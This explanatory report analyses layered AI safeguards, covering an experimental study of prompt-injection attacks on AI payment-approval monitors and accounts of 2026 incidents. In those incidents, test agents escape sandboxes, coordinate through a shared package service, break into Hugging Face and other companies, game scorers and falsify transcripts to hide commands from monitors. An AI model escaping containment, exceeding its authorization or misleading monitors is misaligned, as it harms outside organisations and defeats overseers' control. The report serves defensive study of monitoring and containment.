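Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion using mathematics. Suppose an attack must get past $n$ defences, each of which fails with probability $p$, and attackers make $N$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

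$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

Each added defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by $1/p$. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, 27 such defences would keep it below 0.1% against five million attempts.

This assumes that the defences fail independently and that attackers learn nothing from their attempts. Lohn also considers attackers who break one defence at a time, where each defence stays broken afterwards. On average, an attacker then needs only

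$$n \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

failed attempts to get through. With 15 defences that each fail 5% of the time, that is 285. If every attempt had to beat all 15 at once, the attacker would need about 30 billion billion.

The defender's best hope here is to detect the attacker in time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, and the defender removes detected attackers and repairs the damage, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is a little under 5%. If the chance of detection is 1%, about 5,700 get through. Using many layers can therefore protect against a learning attacker, but mainly by forcing the attacker to make more attempts that someone might notice.

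Real attackers can sometimes work through AI safeguards this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. Developers can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request and by suspending users who try repeatedly.

OscarD also argues that one strong barrier may be easier to check than many weak ones. Extra layers make it harder to understand a system as a whole, and their interactions can create new faults, such as the 23 unexpected refusals. In the automated search, adding six safeguards to the guard classifier reduced attack success from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that chance could explain. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

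This argument is weakened by the fact that developers may not know whether their strong barrier is actually strong. The guard classifier looked excellent until the researchers tried a different attack. OscarD accepts that even a convincing safety argument may contain an unnoticed flaw, and the commenter zeshen replied that engineers add layers because any barrier can have holes, not to justify using weak ones.

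A single barrier is easier to trust if people can check it without having to imagine every attack. Engineers can inspect a machine and confirm that it has no network connection, but they can't inspect a classifier and confirm that no wording will fool it. Even if a classifier has done very well in tests, it is worth adding a second layer that works differently, but not six more layers that the same search for attacks can defeat.

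## Payment monitors that check different records

Redundant monitors can also check different evidence. Accountants have long used this idea to prevent fraudulent payments. In a three-way match, staff compare a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and a report of what arrived. Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* explains that the buyer prepares both of those documents. A supplier who bills for an invented delivery would therefore also need false records in the buyer's files.

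If different employees handle these steps, stealing from the company takes more than one dishonest person, according to AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*. Software can also do the comparison. One item on a University of Toledo audit checklist is whether computers approve invoices that exactly match the order and delivery data. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a setting that requires approval for invoices that don't match.

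A three-way match can miss fraud. A criminal could copy a genuine invoice and change only the bank account, and the order and delivery report would still agree with it. Companies therefore also check the account against their own file on the vendor and confirm any change of bank details independently.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this principle to AI monitors that approve invoices. In most published designs, every monitor sees the same material, so three monitors that read the same forged invoice may all vote to pay it.

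### Lists of monitors that can fail together

Under a rule that requires approval from seven of twelve monitors, any seven are enough. This makes sense if the monitors fail independently and about equally often. For other cases, designers of distributed systems, in which many computers have to agree even if some are faulty, list the sets of computers that might fail together. They then choose a rule that still works if any one set on the list fails. The list is called a fail-prone system.

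*Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) describes a system whose computers differ in location and operating system. A flaw in one operating system could expose every computer that runs it, and an attack on one site could affect every computer there. A rule based on these groups can tolerate more failures than one that only counts computers.

For AI monitors, the model family can take the place of the operating system, and the record a monitor reads can take the place of the location. Suppose three model families each read three records, making nine monitors. An attacker forges the invoice and also finds a text that deceives every monitor in family A:

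| | Invoice (forged) | Vendor record | Supplier's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A (deceived) | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Family B | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| Family C | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |

Five of the nine monitors approve, so a majority vote would let the fraudulent payment through. Requiring approvals based on two different records wouldn't stop it either, because family A's monitors cover all three records. The company can stop it by setting aside each family in turn and paying only if the remaining approvals are always based on at least two records. Without family A, the only approvals left come from monitors that read the invoice, so the company doesn't pay.

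This rule also lets a genuine payment through if the attacker instead makes the same five monitors refuse it. Families B and C still approve it after checking the vendor record and the website, so approvals based on both records remain whichever family the company sets aside.

No approval threshold works in both cases, because it would have to be at least six to stop the fraud and at most four to allow the genuine payment. Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. There are nine possible attacks of this kind, one for each pairing of a family with a record, and each monitor is vulnerable to five of them. The average attack therefore deceives monitors with five-ninths of the total weight, so at least one attack deceives monitors with that much weight or more. Under that attack, any threshold high enough to stop a fraud is more than the remaining monitors can reach, so it also blocks a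 genuine payment.

If attackers can get frauds approved only by tampering with a record, the company can use a simpler rule and pay whenever monitors reading at least two different records approve. This works because one forged record deceives only the monitors that read it. Zanolini's experiments tested whether AI monitors behave this way.

### Twelve small monitors

In the experiments, an AI agent proposed a payment to a fictional supplier and attached a note explaining it. Zanolini used four small models, from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, and ran each as three monitors, making twelve in total. For each model, one monitor read the invoice email, one read the company's vendor record and one read the supplier's website. All twelve also read the agent's note and checked the payee, account, amount and reference. The experiments did not include a purchase order or delivery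 report.

The attacks altered a record, added deceptive text to a record or the note, or combined these methods. Some aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to block a genuine one. Zanolini tried each attack on 20 payments in a pilot and on 40 in a later confirmation study. An attack's set of joint failures included every monitor it deceived at least half the time.

For the pilot, Zanolini wrote down the hypotheses and their tests in advance, and put all the sets of monitors that might be deceived in one list. The main hypothesis failed because two sets on the list together contained all twelve monitors. In the standard theory, no rule can then stop every fraud and allow every genuine payment, because the same pattern of approvals could come from a genuine payment with one set deceived or from a fraud with the other set deceived.

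However, the sets that approved frauds looked very different from the sets that blocked genuine payments. Each of the largest fraud-approving sets consisted of the four readers of one record. The largest blocking sets had eight to ten monitors and included readers of all three records. Zanolini concluded that the two kinds of set belonged in separate lists. A suitable rule then exists if

$$A \cup R \neq M$$

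for every set $A$ that an attack can deceive into approving a fraud and every set $R$ that an attack can deceive into refusing a genuine payment, where $M$ is the set of all monitors. In other words, at least one monitor must be outside both sets.

Suppose a company uses three payment monitors. Two are language models that read the invoice and the website. The third is a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares data by fixed rules, and it checks the vendor record. If a deceptive note makes both models refuse a genuine payment, only the rule engine approves. If a criminal instead forges the vendor record, again only the rule engine approves. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the votes, so it will either pay the fraud or block the genuine payment.

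Because this explanation came after the pilot, Zanolini turned it into new hypotheses and tested them on new payments and attacks. The confirmation study had 6,560 test cases and recorded 111,752 verdicts.

### What deceived them

In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, all the monitors that were deceived into approving had again read the same record. The design partly explains this, since tampering with a record can't affect a monitor that never reads it. Every monitor read the agent's note, so the evidence from it is more informative. No text in the note made any model family approve half of the frauds. While Zanolini was developing these texts, the most successful one worked on only 8.3% of attempts.

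This result may depend on the monitors' instructions. Before running any attacks, Zanolini rewrote the instructions because one Llama monitor had approved 6 of 20 frauds that contained no deceptive text. Deception might spread further at a company with less careful instructions.

Making monitors refuse genuine payments was much easier. Zanolini aimed each of 38 deceptive notes at one or two model families. Ministral refused at least half of the genuine payments under all 38 notes, Qwen under 17 and Llama under nine. Gemma, the smallest model, refused fewer than half under every note, averaged across its three monitors.

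Language models from different families often share errors. In this study, whether two monitors came from the same family barely predicted whether they would fail together (a correlation of 0.01), while whether they checked the same record was a much better predictor (0.70). These correlations depend on the mix of attacks, many of which worked by altering a record.

Hiding the agent's note from the monitors almost eliminated the problem. No model family then refused more than 6.7% of genuine payments under any attack in that test. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from its classifier's input, which should help for the same reason.

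### Counting records instead of votes

To compare approval rules, Zanolini chose their settings using half of the attacks and tested them on the other half:

| Requirement for paying | Frauds approved | Genuine payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Enough votes, weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of 12 monitors | 0.1% | 33.2% |
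| Any 7 of 12 monitors | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 monitors | 0% | 99.3% |
| Two approvals left after setting aside any one record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Two records left after setting aside any one family | 0% | 20.6% |

The two-record rule had the same miss rate as the best vote count but blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer genuine payments (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini had predicted an advantage of at least five points. When the settings were chosen without using attacks on one family and then tested only on attacks on that family, the advantage was 3.6 to 5.3 points. Nearly all the genuine payments in these tests were under attack, so a company should expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

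The two-record rule can still fail if a forged record causes the monitors that read it to approve a fraud and one other monitor makes an unrelated error. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) allows for such unrelated failures in its lists of computers that might fail together. Zanolini tried a similar precaution by requiring that, for any one record, at least two approvals come from monitors that don't read it. This stopped the remaining frauds but blocked 13.2% of genuine payments, far more than Zanolini had predicted.

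The last row is the stricter rule from the nine-monitor example. It protects against an attack that deceives a whole family into approving frauds. Zanolini never found such an attack, and leaving out this protection lowers the false alarm rate by almost 20 percentage points. But Zanolini used a small model to write the attacks, so the failed search is weak evidence that a better-equipped attacker would also fail.

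### A backup that text can't persuade

The confirmation study also found that no rule could withstand the worst attacks on the twelve monitors. One note aimed at Gemma made ten of them refuse genuine payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule could handle both cases correctly.

Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so. Zanolini had also written six notes to break the condition by targeting two families at once. All six failed, and the note that succeeded targeted only one family, so even the person designing the attacks did not predict which one would be worst.

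Zanolini had also planned a test with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the proposed payment with the vendor record. The deceptive note had no effect on the rule engine, so approvals under the Gemma attack again came from two records, and the condition then held for every attack in the study. With the rule engine, the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of genuine payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

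A rule engine is a good backup for language models because it fails for different reasons, although it can't interpret an email or judge whether an explanation makes sense. The other twelve monitors could outvote it in a majority vote, but under the two-record rule it can supply the second record even if most of the language models refuse.

Using monitors that check different records does not protect against every combination of attacks. If an attacker forges the invoice and makes every language model refuse, only the rule engine approves, and the genuine payment doesn't go through. To ensure genuine payments go through when an attacker can forge $b$ records and manipulate every language model, a company needs $2b+1$ monitors that text can't manipulate, each checking a separate record, so it needs three if the attacker can forge one record.

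Zanolini concedes that if all three records were structured tables, three rule engines could do this job without AI. Language models are more useful when a monitor has to find an amount in an email or check a contract clause.

### More capable models

Zanolini also replayed 340 cases from the pilot on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. These tests were not preregistered. The deceptive text caused only one wrong verdict among the first three models, when Argon blocked a genuine payment. But all three were wrong every time their own record contained a forged account or amount, because even a more capable model can't recognise a convincing forgery if it has nothing to compare it with.

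Deceptive notes made DeepSeek refuse 45% of the genuine payments they targeted. With three DeepSeek monitors, the two-record rule and a majority vote both blocked 34.5% of genuine payments in the final comparison. With Opus and Astra, neither rule made any mistakes. The two-record rule therefore did better than a majority vote only when attackers could persuade some monitors but not others.

Most of these attacks had been written for the small models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the stronger models would resist new attacks. Zanolini tailored attacks only to Opus. Those attacks got no frauds approved in 640 attempts, but caused 11 of 640 genuine payments to be blocked.

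Those 11 refusals led to the unexpected finding that Opus refused 30% of genuine payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering. The other three models refused none of them. If every monitor has to approve, one suspicious-looking invoice can block a genuine payment, but under the two-record rule the readers of the other two records can still approve it.

### Tasks with and without independent records

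Payment approval is unusually well suited to this method because the facts are easy to check and each of Zanolini's three records contained everything a monitor needed, including the bank account. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats the account as a detail that usually has only one source. In its system, the account has to match both the payee's name at the bank and a list of approved accounts.

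Their system also counts independent sources. In one experiment, five models each read five documents about a payment, and in the attacked cases one document contained deceptive instructions. Four of the models followed the instructions when they read that document alone. Agents that relied on those models' own proposals made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks, while the system that counted sources made none. This supports Zanolini's main finding, although 54 attacks per model can't rule out a failure rate of about 5%.

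Pandey and colleagues also measured how often independent records exist. They define a fact's number of independent sources as the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every record of it. If three national sanctions lists copy an entry from a United Nations list, corrupting the UN list affects all three, so the lists count as one source.

Of 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, 74.6% had entries based on one source and only 14.9% had entries based on three or more. These figures overstate how many sources are independent, because the researchers could not trace every shared origin. They also checked 450 software packages for records confirming where the code came from. About 16% seemed to have three such records, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, a site that hosts code, so no package had more than two independent sources.

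If two records disagree, a monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which record is correct. If an attacker may have corrupted $k$ sources, the monitor needs more than $2k$ independent sources to identify the correct value, or at least three when $k = 1$. Records can also lose their independence without the company noticing. If a clerk updates the vendor record from a forged email, that record and the email are no longer independent evidence.

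Zanolini expects the approach to work for refunds, address changes and requests for access to computer systems, where companies often have separate records to check. It is less certain to work for software changes. A monitor could compare the new code with tests and a written specification, but if the agent wrote the tests, they aren't independent of the code.

The method also can't detect an improper request that matches every record. For example, a criminal who takes over a manager's account could request payment to a real supplier for goods nobody ordered. Zanolini excluded such cases from the study. He suggested that monitors could also read purchase orders, but nobody has tested this with AI monitors.

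Classifiers that block weapons misuse usually have even less to check, because neither the request nor the answer reliably shows whether the user is a vaccine researcher. A company can create a separate record by vetting users, but only for those who apply.

Monitors that try to detect whether an AI system is scheming have the fewest independent records to check, because nobody has a separate record of what a model intends. A developer can still check the agent's account of its actions against network logs and file histories that the agent can't alter, but a monitor that reads these records may not detect a plan until the agent has started to carry it out.

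## The 2026 containment failure at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For weeks beforehand, OpenAI's security tools and staff had detected some of the agents' activity. After an alert in June, on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Responders made repairs in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within days.

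### An isolated environment with one way out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI gave each run its own container, a software environment closed off from the rest of the machine. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it controlled the container's network connections separately, so an agent that broke out would still face the network controls.

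Agents sometimes need outside software. OpenAI ran an internal package service, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory, that fetched this software from the internet for them, and it didn't let them contact public sites directly. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages through this service. A security tool monitored the research systems and alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity.

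OpenAI had reasonably switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber work, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks software if it refuses to try. The company later found that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on the test as unsafe, but the test required that kind of work.

The agents needed a monitor that could tell an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else. OpenAI's coding product already had a monitor closer to this, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI had not used this reviewer in the test, but in preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

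### One service behind several barriers

The package service weakened all three of OpenAI's seemingly separate barriers: the container, the network controls and the separation between agents. The service had its own internet connection, so an agent that found the right flaw could send requests out through it. Many workloads also logged in to it with the same credential.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the service also didn't keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see traces of one another's work and leave messages. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

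This is a common-cause failure like the one in the opening section, where a network filter and a classifier relied on the same file of approved addresses. An agent also needed to get past only one of the two barriers, the network controls or the package service, so it could still go through the service however much OpenAI hardened the network controls.

Sharing also made each discovery more dangerous. If 10,000 separate agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, one escapes on average. If the agents can leave messages for each other, all 10,000 could use that one discovery to escape. In the actual test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

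OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their work, but none of these was rare in this test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to persist and to work with other agents. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the package service since May.

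### Three warnings

The first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file that it needed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, six weeks before the attack. But the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

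On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The security tool raised an alert the next day because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network.

Both the tool and the investigation had worked, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking exercise, which may be why the scanning didn't seem urgent. The agents kept control of the service for another week.

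The agents then sent the service so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. The crash triggered another alert, and responders found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. They also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. At first this seemed to work, since three attempts to reach the internet on 6 July failed.

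But the rebuilt service was still a route that many agents shared, and the responders had blocked only the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet. They later used another previously unknown flaw in the service to get around the network controls.

The main model was also an adaptive attacker, because blocking one route did not remove its tendency to look for others. OpenAI had trained it while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on, and that some had earned rewards by doing so.

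### From the break-in to the alert

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. The agent tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service. The next day, another agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

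Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many already had the answers but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

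The models' training to behave well was another layer of defence, and it worked for some agents. About 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, although some may have finished before it began. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and refused to take part. But posts on the message board could defeat this layer too. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but carried on after another agent posted "GO".

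Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security tool did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July, more than eight days after confidential data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers. That alert concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own research systems.

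That attack continued after the alert. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had just detected them. A monitor is much less useful as a backup if the systems it protects store its credentials.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff realised that their company and Hugging Face had records of the same theft. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Neither company had worked out the connection before they compared records.

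The agents' own records were less reliable. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification, all of it small in scale, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may be compatible, since a log can accurately record a misleading command. But a monitor that reads only the transcript could miss what an agent did.

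This account of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company responded or planned to prevent a recurrence.

### The workloads that OpenAI monitored

OpenAI had another monitor that might have caught the agents earlier. AI models read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concentrated this monitoring on the internal use of its leading models and on their reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI considered these "the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

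OpenAI states that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so the ExploitGym runs were not covered. Coverage of the priority workloads was also incomplete. It included many of the main training runs and most internal coding work.

In practice, this choice worked like a probabilistic screen, because it left some workloads without a monitor on the grounds that others were more dangerous. But OpenAI has described only a ranking, without the estimated frequency and limit that nuclear operators use. A company can use a ranking to decide where to put its first monitor, but the next workload on the list may still be far too dangerous to leave unmonitored.

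The ranking is also hard to defend by OpenAI's own criteria. The ExploitGym agents had advanced abilities, tools and a route to a network, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards. The tests may have looked safe because they ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If so, OpenAI left out the monitor because it trusted the containment layer, and the monitor would have been missing when the company needed a backup.

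OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but it probably overstates how good the earlier monitors were, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert also might not have been enough to prevent the breach, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

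#### What partial coverage costs

The effect of leaving workloads out is easy to calculate. If a monitor covers a share $c$ of dangerous sessions and misses a share $m$ of those it covers, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - c(1-m)$$

If a monitor misses 1% of the dangerous sessions it checks, 1% of all dangerous sessions get through at full coverage, about 7% at 94% coverage, and about 26% at 75% coverage. A perfect monitor would reduce the last two figures only to 6% and 25%, so extending the monitor to more sessions would help far more than making it more accurate.

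Those coverage figures come from a second investigation, which METR and Redwood Research conducted between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The calculation assumes that dangerous sessions are spread evenly over the traffic. If agents behave worse when unmonitored, or if the unmonitored work is inherently more dangerous, the true miss rate will be higher. For the ExploitGym runs, $c$ was zero.

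The investigators also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the investigators have not verified this.

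### The redesign

OpenAI changed both its containment layers and its monitoring after the incident:

| Before the incident | After |
|---|---|
| Many workloads depended on one package service | OpenAI removed the service from this research environment |
| A flaw in a supporting service could open the internet | Separate controls on each sandbox and on the wider cluster of machines both limit network access |
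| Containers isolated the agents | Virtual machines isolate high-risk workloads from the computers they run on |
| Chain-of-thought monitors left out the evaluations | They cover all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| On-call staff could let a suspicious test continue | Staff have to pause the activity unless they can show that a critical alert is false |

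OpenAI designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. This rule closely resembles the single-failure criterion. It would have excluded the July design, in which the package service alone was enough to give an agent such access.

Withstanding any single compromise is still a modest standard for this kind of attacker. The July agents deliberately combined several flaws and shared what they found, so a system that meets this standard may still fail if two compromises occur together. OpenAI accepts that no single control is fully reliable and says the layers must be independent, but it gives no figure for how often they might fail together.

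#### Classifiers on every token

The new monitoring works as a cascade. Classifiers check every token the model produces by reading its internal activity, much like the probes that Anthropic and Google use. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute, which examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and their order.

Checking every token helps when a long session contains only one dangerous step, but if the classifiers miss that step, the investigators never examine it. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all use of its Astra models with tools.

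OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models in the workloads it covers. Anthropic's weapons classifiers add only about 1%, but they have a much narrower job. A 20% increase gives a company a financial incentive to leave some workloads unmonitored, especially those that seem safe.

#### The 30-minute limits

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring identifies a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when responders knew roughly what the agents were doing and still saw no need to stop them.

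The limits may still be too long, since an hour could pass between detection and a pause even if everyone follows the procedure. On 11 July, agents posted credentials for Hugging Face's production systems on the message board 26 minutes after the company's servers first leaked confidential data. A monitor would have had earlier chances to catch these agents, but a faster attack might give no such warning. OpenAI says it eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

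### The September escape

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks during the summer while it made these changes. It also removed live internet access from training and built an "offline world" of saved web pages for its models to use.

On 20 September, a model escaped its offline environment through a network misconfiguration. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that the model then contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. That is five times as long as OpenAI gives its staff to decide whether a critical alert is false.

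Kahn (2026) was right to call the July upgrades insufficient in the Fortune report *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, because the containment layer and the shutdown had both failed. But the monitor did much better than its predecessor. In July, the agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again and had teams of its own models attack the new defences. The attacking agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

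Some weaknesses came from things that supposedly separate parts still shared. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how agents on different tasks found a way to communicate through the computer's processor, even though they no longer shared a package service. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program that many other programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Two programs from different suppliers could therefore have failed because of the same flaw.

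OpenAI's main reassurance was that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is encouraging, but it describes containment and monitoring combined, not containment alone. Routes that the monitors would detect, or that are difficult to find, could still exist. The claim also depends on monitors that OpenAI had only recently expanded. By October, the company had made these large-scale attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can continue, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

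OpenAI first described a "highly isolated environment", but in November 2026 it wrote that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It was monitoring all internal uses of its leading models with tools, continuing to attack its own defences, and training without live internet access. It intends to keep the internet restriction until its other safeguards improve enough, but has not said how much they must improve.

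### Would a better sandbox have held?

Many people thought that OpenAI could have avoided the failure with a properly configured sandbox. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that almost every post he wrote online attracted five to ten comments telling the company to improve its sandboxes or disconnect its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his reply that training requires many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

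Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, provides evidence for both sides. He points out that the package service was the agents' only permitted route to the network, and that they got through by combining previously unreported flaws. Correct settings and up-to-date software would not have removed those flaws. This is a strong argument against the claim that careful configuration alone would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

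However, Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service in early July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. According to OpenAI, agents used a recent, publicly known operating-system flaw on 19 July to take over more of its research systems. Better maintenance could have made that attack harder, but it wouldn't have prevented the earlier breach of Hugging Face, which the agents carried out by other means.

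The critics' argument is stronger if "properly configured" means the sandbox has no connection to the internet, even through another service. The agents would then have needed a different way out in July. OpenAI has since adopted much of this design, which suggests live access was less necessary than the engineer implied.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that full disconnection was worth the cost for one company acting alone. He argued that separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. The offline world avoids much of that expense because OpenAI uses network controls and virtual machines instead of moving its staff. But people have to set up those controls correctly and keep the software updated, and one configuration mistake allowed the September escape.

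So a sandbox with no faults would have held, but OpenAI had no way of knowing whether the July sandbox had any, even though it had tested it before use. The security company Rapid7 concludes that teams should layer and monitor isolation rather than assume it works, and should treat package services and testing tools as part of the security boundary. Similar escapes at Anthropic and Google make it harder to blame OpenAI's configuration alone.

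The two escapes at OpenAI are good evidence that a sandbox needs a monitor that doesn't depend on it, although two is a small sample and the agents behaved differently in each. In September the sandbox failed again, but this time OpenAI knew about it within minutes.

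## One testing contractor used by several laboratories

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026. All three companies were testing their models with the same contractor, Irregular. The models didn't have to escape from a sandbox first, because an internet connection that should have been closed was open.

### What the models did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models attacked real targets instead.

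In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and it reached a database of real customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

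Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta didn't name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

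On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one company shared its name with the fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password to get in. It entered the other two companies' systems with login details it had found in public records. Google said that Gemini stopped each time and caused no harm.

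### Whether the cause was the same

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that every disclosure after 30 July concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. In it, a model helps a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular normally checks that its invented company names aren't in use, but it missed a little-known web address. The instructions gave the location of the simulated target on Irregular's own network, but in a handful of runs, models from several laboratories targeted the real address instead.

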